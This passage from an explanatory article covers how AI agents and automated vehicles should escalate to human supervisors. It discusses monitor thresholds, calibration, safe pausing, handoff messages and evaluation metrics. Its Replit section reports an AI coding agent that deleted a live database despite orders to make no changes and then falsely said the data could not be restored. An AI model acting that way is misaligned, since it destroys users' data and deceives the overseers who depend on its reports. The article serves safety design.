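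In Shaikh's simulation, this threshold was 0.83 at the first token and 0.75 at the last. The small model's usual success rate was 0.60, so the rule escalated 62% of questions after a single token. The rule ignores the chance that later tokens will show whether escalation is needed. The exact solution, calculated backwards from the last token, kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, then raised it to 0.75. Overall, it escalated 40% of questions instead of 68% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%, at lower cost.

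That schedule would be risky for a handoff to a slow supervisor. Before the last token, the small model escalates only when failure is almost certain, because waiting does little harm if the larger model answers at once and is equally likely to succeed whenever it takes over. The simulated signals were so clear that most escalations still came within the first few tokens, but with weaker signals more would come at the end. When a human helps, the chance of success has to fall as the deadline approaches, so the best policy will escalate earlier. Although the assumption about help is unrealistic, it is realistic to assume that the small model never observes its failure directly and has to infer it from noisy signals.

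Shaikh also tried a simpler, fixed-threshold rule on 257 programming tasks. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer, little better than guessing, to 0.76 at the end. At a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. This took slightly fewer generated tokens than running the small model alone, because the small model abandoned many answers early. The result supports escalating partway through an answer, but the experiment didn't test the exact schedule.

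Every such rule depends on an accurate estimate. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations also became rarer, although the small model still needed as much help.

### When one error makes another more likely

The risk can also change suddenly after a mistake, since an agent may base its next steps on it. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a *Hawkes process*, in which every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors:

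error rate now = base rate + the sum of *φ*(time since each past error),

where *φ* shrinks as the error recedes into the past. If the base rate is one error an hour and a new error adds two, the rate jumps to three an hour and then drifts back to one. A supervisor who has just seen an error should therefore accept weaker evidence for taking over, and can relax after a quiet period.

The researchers used logs of coding agents to test whether past errors help predict later ones. They fitted their model to part of the data and evaluated it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors. Including the error history improved the log likelihood of the errors' timing by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), a modest gain equivalent to about 21% higher likelihood per error. Error history also improved predictions in a second dataset of 950 agent runs. The labels in the coding logs are provisional, and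 errors may cluster partly because some sessions are harder than others.

The evidence for better handoffs comes only from a simulation, in which a learned policy chose when to switch between a human working with AI assistance and an AI working alone. On a score that combined project quality, risk and costs, the policy scored −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 when the AI kept control throughout. The human was in control for more of the time when errors were more contagious, rising from 0.9% at half the baseline effect to 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline.

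Yan and colleagues allow for a delay before a handoff. The policy sets the rate of switching, and at a constant rate *ν* the average wait is 1/*ν*. But the policy can shorten that wait by accepting a higher penalty, whereas a real supervisor in a meeting may not respond any faster. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each error as soon as it happens. The researchers leave detection delays to future work and note that errors could accumulate before a delayed takeover.

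### When stepping in does more harm than good

The hundred-run calculation assumes that a false alarm only wastes time. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that stepping in can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. They trained a small language model as a *critic* to predict whether an agent would fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The system did this automatically, without handing control to a person.

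The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 across three agents. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, undoing actions cut the agent MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while it left another agent, GLM-4.7, at 70.3%. The critic was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax's runs (AUROC 0.90), but the larger problem was how MiniMax responded to correction.

To compare the harm with the benefit, let *p* now be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention. Let *r* be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

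*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*.

This is positive if *p* · (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so intervention helps only when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a 50-task pilot with the agent Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the household tasks in a text world, *r* was 0.12 and *d* was 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, so intervention should help, by about

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045.

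In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically reliable gain was 2.8 percentage points. The pilot predicted the direction correctly, but the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each pass, which is too few to estimate *d* or set a threshold precisely.

On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds with Qwen-3-8B, and all of them lowered its success rate. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in failing runs would have gained only 4 to 8 points across the three agents. All the harm they observed on HotPotQA came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it often already had the right answer and then abandoned it. They recommend not intervening that early.

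Early requests for human help can still be harmless, because a person can inspect a working run and leave it alone. But a hurried supervisor can also break a working run. If one false alarm in five ruined a migration, the net benefit at 5 points per interruption would fall to −6 for minute 25 and 215 for minute 35. Late help also lowers *r*. If only 40% of the ALFWorld interventions had arrived in time but the rest had still disrupted the agent, the threshold would have been 0.56 / (0.4 × 0.12 + 0.56), or 92%, and stepping in would no longer have helped.

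### Setting the threshold from past runs

A designer who can't put a price on failures and interruptions can instead limit the false-alarm rate. *Conformal calibration* does this using a set of successful runs that the monitor didn't see in training:

1. Record the highest risk score in each of the *n* runs.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

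With 99 runs and *α* = 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands above the threshold is at most 10%. The method needs at least nine runs for a 10% limit, but it works for any distribution of scores.

Using the highest score from the whole run is essential because a monitor that raised a false alarm in 1% of steps, independently, would raise at least one in 63% of 100-step runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on complete runs for this reason, and because scores within a run are related to each other. The threshold can still vary over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each step, based on how scores usually develop in successful runs.

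The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures. Huang and colleagues calibrated a simplified version of PrefixGuard that sorts runs into a few risk levels. At a 10% limit, 25 of the 48 trained monitors never raised an alarm in testing. Too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level, so raising alarms even at that level would have exceeded the limit.

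Designers can also limit the average share of failures that a monitor misses. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch simulated drone flights and stop those that looked unsafe. Their monitor raises an alarm when the drone's state is within a certain distance of a state in which an earlier flight became unsafe. They set this distance so that, on average, the monitor misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights. With 25 unsafe examples, the lowest share they can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%.

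An alarm that sounds at the exact moment the flight becomes unsafe satisfies this guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any lead time. Feldman and colleagues suggest labelling a state several steps earlier instead. For a handoff, a designer can label the last state that still leaves the required lead time. The guarantee then covers on-time warnings, but false alarms will probably become more common because earlier states look more like those in successful runs.

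### When the guarantee lapses

Conformal guarantees assume that new runs are *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that break this assumption for robots, including new surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors. For software agents, switching to a new model can also break it. Dubey found that a monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms in most healthy runs of another.

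Feldman and colleagues tested such a change by varying which side of a room their simulated drone started from. The miss rate stayed near the intended 5% as long as the calibration data included crashes on both sides, even in different proportions. When crashes on one side were missing from the data, the miss rate rose as flights there became more common. When they also made the drone avoid every state that would set off the alarm, it still crashed in 32% of flights, in places the alarm didn't cover.

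The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can produce more false alarms than the limit allows, even under unchanged conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 14 trials with simulated robots. A common conformal method stayed within its false-alarm limit in only 57 to 71% of the trials on familiar tasks, depending on the limit, and in at most 21% on new ones.

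Their own method looks for a threshold that meets two targets with 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected by the time they begin. It gives no threshold if the data can't support both, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials. Whenever it gave one, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of those trials. Refusing to set a threshold is useful because the designer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. But a warning when the failure begins may be too late for a person, so for a handoff the second target must allow for the time a person needs to take over.

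### How false alarms change the next response

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if failures are rare. If a share *π* of runs fail, the monitor catches a share *β* of them and the false-alarm rate is *α*, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

*πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

If one run in 100 fails, and an alarm goes off in 90% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones, only about 8% of alarms are genuine. A supervisor will soon learn to expect that nothing is wrong when the alarm goes off.

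*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which produces many false alarms. People then trust the alarms less, respond to fewer of them and take longer when they do respond, which researchers call the *cry wolf* effect.

Early warnings are especially likely to look like false alarms, even when they were reasonable at the time, because the danger may disappear after the warning, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out. Another experiment, *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, gave drivers alerts about approaching emergency vehicles. At the third event, drivers who had received only true alerts moved over faster than those who had received false ones. Drivers who had received two false alerts did no worse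 than those who had received one, so much of the damage may come from the first.

Other findings are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, but also studies in which drivers responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not the warnings were highly reliable. The paper also cites a study in which people who had learned to ignore an unreliable system coped better when it missed a real danger. How strongly false alarms affect people who supervise software agents remains uncertain.

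In the hundred-run calculation, at 5 points per interruption, the effect would make warning at minute 25 worse than warning at minute 35 only if fewer than 61% of the earlier takeovers were in time, assuming the later ones stay at 40%. The table used 98% for the earlier takeovers, but that figure may fall after a month in which 30 of every 38 alarms are false. Designers should therefore measure takeover times with the mix of true and false alarms that supervisors will receive in practice, and use those measurements to recalculate the best warning time.

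## Making the request and keeping things safe until someone answers

After the monitor raises an alarm, the supervisor needs to understand the problem quickly. Meanwhile, the system has to avoid making the problem worse and have a plan in case nobody answers. Vehicle rules cover these steps in the most detail.

### How a car hands over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It sets this sequence for a driver who doesn't respond:

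| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, stops any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on |
| Standstill | Switches the automation off and stays put until someone drives |

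After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise it is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach. The driver can still take over while the car slows down.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in the ten seconds of waiting and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore has to ask at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, before the point by which it must have stopped.

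For an unexpected event, the car only has to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation requires sensors with a forward range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. The car covers that distance in 4.2 seconds, so the driver may have less than ten seconds before reaching a stationary lorry. The car has to brake by itself, and at 5 m/s² it needs 130 metres to stop. The ten-second rule only limits how soon the car may stop waiting for the driver to respond.

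An early alert can prepare a driver for the request to take over. In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) had people use their phones in a driving simulator. Drivers who heard an alert before the request looked at the road more before the handoff and put their task aside sooner than drivers who heard only the request.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is able to respond. If the car hasn't detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it warns the driver. If nothing changes within 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over. This check can reveal a sleeping driver before there is a hazard.

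### Confirming that the person has control

Drivers often touch the wheel before they look at the road, so a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that they understand the situation. Under the United Nations regulation, when a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the automation switches off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from their gaze or head position.

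However, a driver can also switch the automation off by holding the wheel and braking harder than the car is, and the system doesn't separately check the driver's attention in this case. A driver who brakes and then does nothing more can therefore count as being in control.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted proposals in autumn 2026 for stricter checks in the newer UN rules. Drivers would have to respond appropriately before the car treated them as ready. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. If the driver still wasn't ready when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handoff, tell the driver why and bring itself to a safe state.

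Under another of these proposals, a car with too little time left for a handoff would go straight to its safe fallback without attempting one. The group also wants the rules to state that an early notice doesn't start the handoff procedure. Otherwise, a manufacturer might avoid early notices because they would start the procedure's countdown.

The rules they want to amend are new. A UN forum approved them in June 2026 as the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version, Regulation 185, binds countries that apply it, while a parallel text serves as a template for others, including the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six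 months to object to Regulation 185, so it can't count as adopted until early 2027.

Regulation 157 sets times in seconds, but the new rules rely more on a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe and on monitoring after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, says that in cars that need a human fallback, the system has to check that the person is ready before handing over. If the person doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a full stop with the parking brake on, which could be in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, but doesn't prescribe how the car should get there.

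British law doesn't set a number of seconds either. Under Part 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), the government must require, as far as practicable, a warning period long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must drive safely and legally throughout that period, give another signal when it ends, and respond safely if the person hasn't taken over. Anyone who may legally use the car, including people with disabilities, must also be able to perceive the request. A manufacturer would struggle to show this if it tested only young drivers with good hearing.

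### What the message should contain

A good request spares the supervisor some of the work of reconstructing what the agent has done. For the database migration, it might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move the customer database to the new system, then delete the old tables |
| Progress | All 40 tables copied, 31 checked |
| Reason for asking | 1,914 orders have different dates in the new copy |
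| Saved state | Old tables intact, checkpoint saved at minute 27 |
| Suggested next step | Cancel the deletion, correct the date format and copy the orders again |
| Deadline and default | Deletion is due at minute 40 and won't run without approval |

The deadline and default help a supervisor with several open requests decide which to answer first. They also show what will happen if the supervisor does nothing.

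A driving experiment supports giving the reason. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of 64 people in a simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "the car is braking", drove poorly. Those who heard why, such as "obstacle ahead", drove better and preferred the message. Hearing both produced the safest driving, but people liked it less. The car didn't ask anyone to take over, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons shorten takeover time.

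The best evidence for a full, structured message comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced a standard format called I-PASS. The departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists the actions needed and gives plans for what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeats the main points. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

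The hospitals introduced training and other changes along with the format, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one item, but it does show that handoffs can improve without becoming longer. Asking the receiver to repeat the main points also translates well to software. Before approving the deletion of a table, the supervisor could type the table's name, which is harder to do absentmindedly than pressing "approve".

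How much a request should include depends on the time left, as it did for Hsu and colleagues' simulated pilot. A car with four seconds left should just tell the driver to brake, while an agent with an hour can send the whole table. A busy supervisor may also accept the suggested next step without checking it. Showing the evidence beside the suggestion, such as three of the mismatched orders, lets the supervisor check it quickly.

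No published experiment seems to have varied these items one at a time for people who supervise software agents. A team could do this with its own requests by leaving the suggested step out of a random half and comparing how long supervisors take to reach a correct decision.

### How a pause moves the last useful moment

Stopping the car before a hazard removes the deadline for avoiding the crash, because the driver can now take ten minutes without hitting anything. Software can gain time in the same way. If a system can safely hold back the harmful action for an extra time *H*, a request with lead time *ℓ* leads to a rescue in time with probability

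*F*(*ℓ* + *H*),

where *F*(*t*) is again the share of takeovers, including repair, finished within *t*.

In the database example, if the warning comes at minute 35, holding the deletion for ten minutes raises the chance of rescue from 40% to 98%. In the 40% of cases where the repair is finished by minute 40, the deletion needn't be delayed.

A pause can also change which warning time is best, because it lets the system wait for better evidence without using up the time the supervisor has to respond. In the earlier calculation for a hundred migrations, warning at minute 25 was worth 594 points and warning at minute 35 was worth 295. With a ten-minute hold, the later warning prevents a loss of 9 × 100 × 0.98 = 882 points, and interruptions reduce the net benefit to 817. Even if the system held all 13 flagged migrations, the later warning would still be better as long as each hold subtracted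 less than about 17 points.

The pause must take effect before the harm occurs, just as a car has to start braking while it still has room to stop. For software, the deadline is what *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls the *action commit*, the moment a tool call leaves the system and has an effect outside it. A control program can block the call before then, but afterwards it has to repair the effects. If a separate scheduled program will delete the tables, the hold has to be built into that program.

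### Safe waiting for software, and its price

Designers can combine several ways of waiting safely:

| Method | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A way to save the agent's state and resume later | Other work stalls, logins expire, and the saved state may go out of date |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Saved copies, and a way to reverse each outside effect | Storage, plus the loss of good work done since the checkpoint |
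| Reversible work only | Permissions that block deletions, payments and messages to outsiders | Some of the work may prove useless once the answer arrives |
| Expiry into a safe default | A time limit and an action that is safe without approval | The task may remain unfinished |

Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, describes similar tools in a proposed control system for agents. One of them, "narrow", lets an agent continue with fewer permissions, which is a practical way to limit it to reversible work. "Rollback" returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and tries to reverse any outside effects since then. Tallam considers it the most demanding of the tools to support. A program can restore a table from a backup, but some effects can't be undone, such as an email that a customer has already read.

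In Tallam's definition of a pause, the agent resumes when the required condition is met or when an optional time limit expires. Resuming at the time limit would be dangerous in a handoff. If the agent pauses before deleting a database and the supervisor is asleep, the deletion will go ahead when the limit passes. Tallam's "defer" suits handoffs better because at the deadline the control program reconsiders and may pause again or escalate to a person. "Escalate" waits for an explicit answer, which keeps the data safe but could leave the task stuck indefinitely.

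A designer can avoid both problems by giving each request two time limits. If nobody answers before the first limit, the request goes to a second person. If nobody answers before the second limit, the agent takes the safe default and records that nobody approved the original action. For the database, the default is to keep both sets of tables and cancel the deletion. The company pays for extra storage, and someone finishes the migration in the morning.

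Stopping is sometimes an unsafe default. A car standing in a fast lane can cause a crash, which is why Regulation 157 gives preference to a safer stopping place when the car can reach one. An agent that pauses halfway through a security update may leave a server exposed. The designer has to choose the default for each kind of action and test it, ideally by letting some requests expire on purpose in a practice environment.

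Tallam tested the program that makes the control decisions, and each decision took only a few microseconds. The complete system has not yet been tested on a live agent benchmark, so its effect on real handoffs is unknown.

### Tesla's Autopilot

In June 2022, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Drivers in experiments typically need far longer than that to take over, so Autopilot gave up control too late for a handoff.

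In the crashes where NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. But in four of the 11 crashes with more detailed data, the car went through its final stretch on Autopilot without reminding the driver to pay attention.

A request at the moment the scene became visible would have given the driver about eight seconds, close to the average recommended time budget. Many drivers could have braked or changed lanes in that time. But the car could have issued the request then only if it had recognised the danger, and NHTSA's finding doesn't show that it had. Reminders that kept the driver's eyes on the road would have helped even if the car had not recognised the danger by then.

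### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at night while the captain was resting. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, one co-pilot pulled the nose up, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly safely. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

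The pilots had far more time than the Tesla drivers, but they never worked out what was happening. One contributing factor the BEA listed was the lack of a clear display of the speed inconsistencies the computers had identified. A message giving the reason (unreliable airspeed) and the next step (a known pitch and thrust setting) might have spared them most of the diagnosis.

The autopilot could hardly have requested a takeover much earlier, since the sensors froze suddenly. But the crew knew they were approaching bad weather, and a notice at that point could have prompted them to agree who would fly and what to do if the speed readings failed. If the system could safely hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady without speed readings, doing so for a short time after the fault would also have given the pilots longer to understand it. It is impossible to know whether either change would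 have prevented the crash, as the pilots also misjudged several warnings they did receive.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to his public posts, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

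Lemkin had no chance to prevent the deletion because the agent never asked him first. Even a request seconds before the command would have been enough if the system had waited for his answer. His instruction to the agent couldn't guarantee this because nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, easier restoration and a mode that limits the agent to planning.

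A supervisor who believed the false statement about restoring the data might have given up or started rebuilding the records by hand. Handoff messages should therefore take information about the saved state from the backup system, not from the agent's own account, and include a link the supervisor can use.

### Responsibility when control arrives too late

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that asking after an accident why the human didn't act can misplace the blame. She writes that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447. Years of reliable automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying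 by hand at high altitude, yet much of the public criticism focused on their mistakes.

Experiments suggest that such blame is common. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in cars with shared control. When only the driver or only the car made a mistake, people blamed whichever had made it. When both did, people blamed the car less. A late handoff easily leads to mistakes by both, because the car misses the hazard and the driver then fails to correct the error.

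One reply to Elish is that people in these systems make choices. A driver who crashes after looking at a phone for eight seconds while using a driver-assistance system has contributed to the crash, and excusing every such driver would remove a reason to pay attention. Courts can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. It held the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, responsible for the other two-thirds.

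This reply is convincing where the person had a fair chance to act. But the threat of blame can't make anyone react in half a second. If only 2% of attentive drivers could have taken over in the time available, a driver's failure to do so is no evidence of carelessness. Whoever designed or approved the system is then mainly responsible for the short warning. The driver may still be to blame for something earlier, such as ignoring reminders.

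Another reply is that the law can settle responsibility in advance. The UN rules for driver-assistance systems, published for the EU on EUR-Lex, leave the driver responsible for control at all times. This rule is clear, but it does little to protect against Elish's problem, because the driver stays responsible even when the system encourages them to relax. For self-driving cars, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that the person in the driving seat need not monitor the road, or respond to events without a request from the car. Under the British Act, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but only until the warning period ends.

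The length of the warning period therefore affects fairness as well as safety. If the period is too short, someone becomes legally responsible before they can use the controls. The same problem arises when a company makes one employee responsible for supervising eight agents and allows five minutes to answer each request. When a request expires unanswered, the company should look first at the number of agents and the time limit, both of which it chose.

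Fair judgements also need good records. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so switching off at the last moment doesn't exempt a crash from reporting. Regulation 157 requires cars to record requests, takeovers and minimal-risk manoeuvres, but the timestamps only need to be accurate to within one second. Such a record can show that the request came before the crash, but not whether the driver had 0.3 or 1.3 seconds of warning.

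## Testing whether warnings come in time

Supervisors of software agents usually have minutes to respond, so an ordinary log can show whether a warning left them enough time to act, whereas crash investigators need timestamps finer than a second because drivers have so little time. Few tests of monitors check this. Most count how many failures a monitor catches, and those that reward early alarms rarely consider how much time a person needs.

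### A test protocol

The test needs complete runs with clock times, some failed and some successful. None of them should have been used to train the monitor or set its threshold.

1. Fix the required lead time *ℓ* before testing any monitor. Take it from the measured response times of the people who will supervise the system, including repair, at the chosen percentile.
2. Mark the last useful moment *L* in every failing run, for the kind of help those people will give. Whoever marks it shouldn't know when the monitor raised its alarms.
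3. Replay each run to the monitor one step at a time, so that it has only the prefix.
4. Record the clock time *w* of the first alarm, including the monitor's own computing time.
5. Report on-time recall beside the false-alarm rate, with the number of runs behind each.

On-time recall is

(failing runs with *L* − *w* ≥ *ℓ*) / (all failing runs).

A replay can easily give the monitor information it would not have had during the live run. If the monitor's input includes "step 14 of 20", it reveals the length of the run, which nobody would know in practice. Rescaling a sensor reading by its highest value in the whole run also reveals something about later steps.

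On-time recall means little unless it is well above the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags a random 10% of runs at the start will have an on-time recall of up to 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On-time recall may also have a maximum below 100%, which the team should report. For example, if help would come too late in 8 of 40 failing runs even with an alarm at the start, no monitor can exceed 80%.

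### Two monitors and 200 runs

Suppose a team tests two monitors on 200 database migrations, of which 40 fail. The last useful moment is again minute 40, and supervisors need 12 minutes.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Flagged with at least 12 minutes left | 12 | 24 |
| Good runs flagged | 16 of 160 | 16 of 160 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
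| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 69% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| **On-time recall** | **30%** | **60%** |

Monitor A has better recall, precision and accuracy because a late alarm counts as much as a timely one in these scores. Two thirds of its correct alarms give the supervisor less than 12 minutes' warning. A team that chose A based on these scores would get half as many timely warnings as with B, for the same number of false alarms.

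With only 40 failing runs, the 95% intervals for on-time recall are wide, at about 18% to 45% for A and 45% to 74% for B. Since both monitors processed the same runs, the team can compare them more precisely by counting the failures that only one of them flagged in time.

On-time recall also has a weakness, because it treats a warning with 11 minutes left as worthless. Suppose monitor A's timely alarms all come at minute 4, monitor B's at minute 25, and all late alarms from both at minute 39. B then saves about 24 databases and A about 12. If the late alarms came at minute 35 instead, when 40% of takeovers still finish in time, B would save about 25 and A about 21. The team should therefore also report the average of *F*(*L* − *w*) over all failing runs, counting a missed failure as zero. This is the share of failures that supervisors would prevent if help always worked when it finished in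 time.

The result can also change with the required lead time. If each supervisor takes on more agents and then needs 20 minutes' warning, B's on-time recall falls from 60% to zero, while A's stays at 30%. Reporting on-time recall for several lead times would show this before supervisors take on more agents.

### Timestep-wise accuracy

Some researchers have tried to combine accuracy and earliness in a single number. Römer and colleagues, who built the robot monitor FIPER, point out that a monitor can get high accuracy by waiting until the last step, and a perfect detection time by flagging every run at the first. Their *timestep-wise accuracy* gives each correctly flagged failure credit for the share of the maximum run length that remains:

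½ × (sum of (1 − *t*ᵢ/*T*) over flagged failures / number of failures + good runs left alone / number of good runs),

where *t*ᵢ is the time of the alarm and *T* the maximum length. The idea is that a monitor that raises the alarm at time *t* in a failing run is right about the outcome from then on.

With the alarm times above, Monitor A scores 0.59 and Monitor B 0.56, so this score also ranks the wrong monitor first. Each of A's alarms at minute 4 scores 0.9 and each of B's at minute 25 scores only 0.375, although both give a supervisor who needs 12 minutes enough time.

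A monitor can also get a higher score by raising alarms early and often. In one FIPER test, a robot arm had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. One of the older monitors raised the alarm after 1% of the run and wrongly flagged 70% of the successful attempts, yet scored 0.64. Another wrongly flagged only 24%, but it caught fewer failures, took longer and scored 0.58. People wouldn't want to respond to the first monitor's alarms when so many are false. A monitor scores 0.5 if it flags every run immediately, never flags a run, or is always right but only at the last step.

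### Penalised detection time

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, proposed a score that doesn't depend on a particular alarm threshold. Their monitor raises the alarm when a robot controller's internal activations look unusual or its successive plans disagree. To evaluate it, they define the *penalised detection time* of a failing run as the share of the run that has passed at the first alarm, or 1 if no alarm comes. For each possible threshold, they calculate the average detection time *D* and the precision *P*. They drop thresholds that another threshold beats on both, sort the rest by precision and calculate

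score = sum of (*P*ₖ − *P*ₖ₋₁) × *D*ₖ,

starting from the precision a monitor gets by flagging everything, which equals the share of runs that fail. Lower scores are better.

This range makes the score depend heavily on the test set. A monitor with no useful signal always has a detection time of 1, so its score is 1 minus the failure rate, which is the robot's success rate. In the paper's own results with the controller X-VLA, the older monitor STAC scored exactly the success rate on five of six tasks, including 0.21 on stacking T-shaped objects and 0.71 on putting blocks in a drawer. A developer could therefore make a worthless monitor look good by testing it on a task the robot nearly always fails.

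Dividing by the success rate removes part of this problem. Relative to a monitor with no signal, Seligmann and colleagues' monitor did better on the drawer task (0.31) than on the stacking task (0.38), where lower is better. Its raw scores, 0.22 on the drawer task and 0.08 on the stacking task, make it look much better at stacking.

A score averaged over thresholds can also hide a bad choice of threshold. On a block-stacking task with another controller, the part of the monitor that checks activations scored 0.31, where lower is better, far ahead of the 0.56 for a monitor with no signal. But at the threshold the researchers set from 20 successful runs, it caught only 3% of failures. They warn that one unusual run in such a small set can push the threshold too high.

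The score doesn't require anyone to mark when a failure began. Seligmann and colleagues argue that marking this takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a robot may retry a failed step. That is fair, but a handoff test needs the last moment when help works, and restarting the run can locate that moment without anyone judging when the failure began. Because the score uses no such deadline, it can't show whether an alarm leaves a person enough time. At the thresholds in the 200-run example, Monitor A has higher precision and a lower average detection time (0.72 against 0.77).

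### Scoring against a time window

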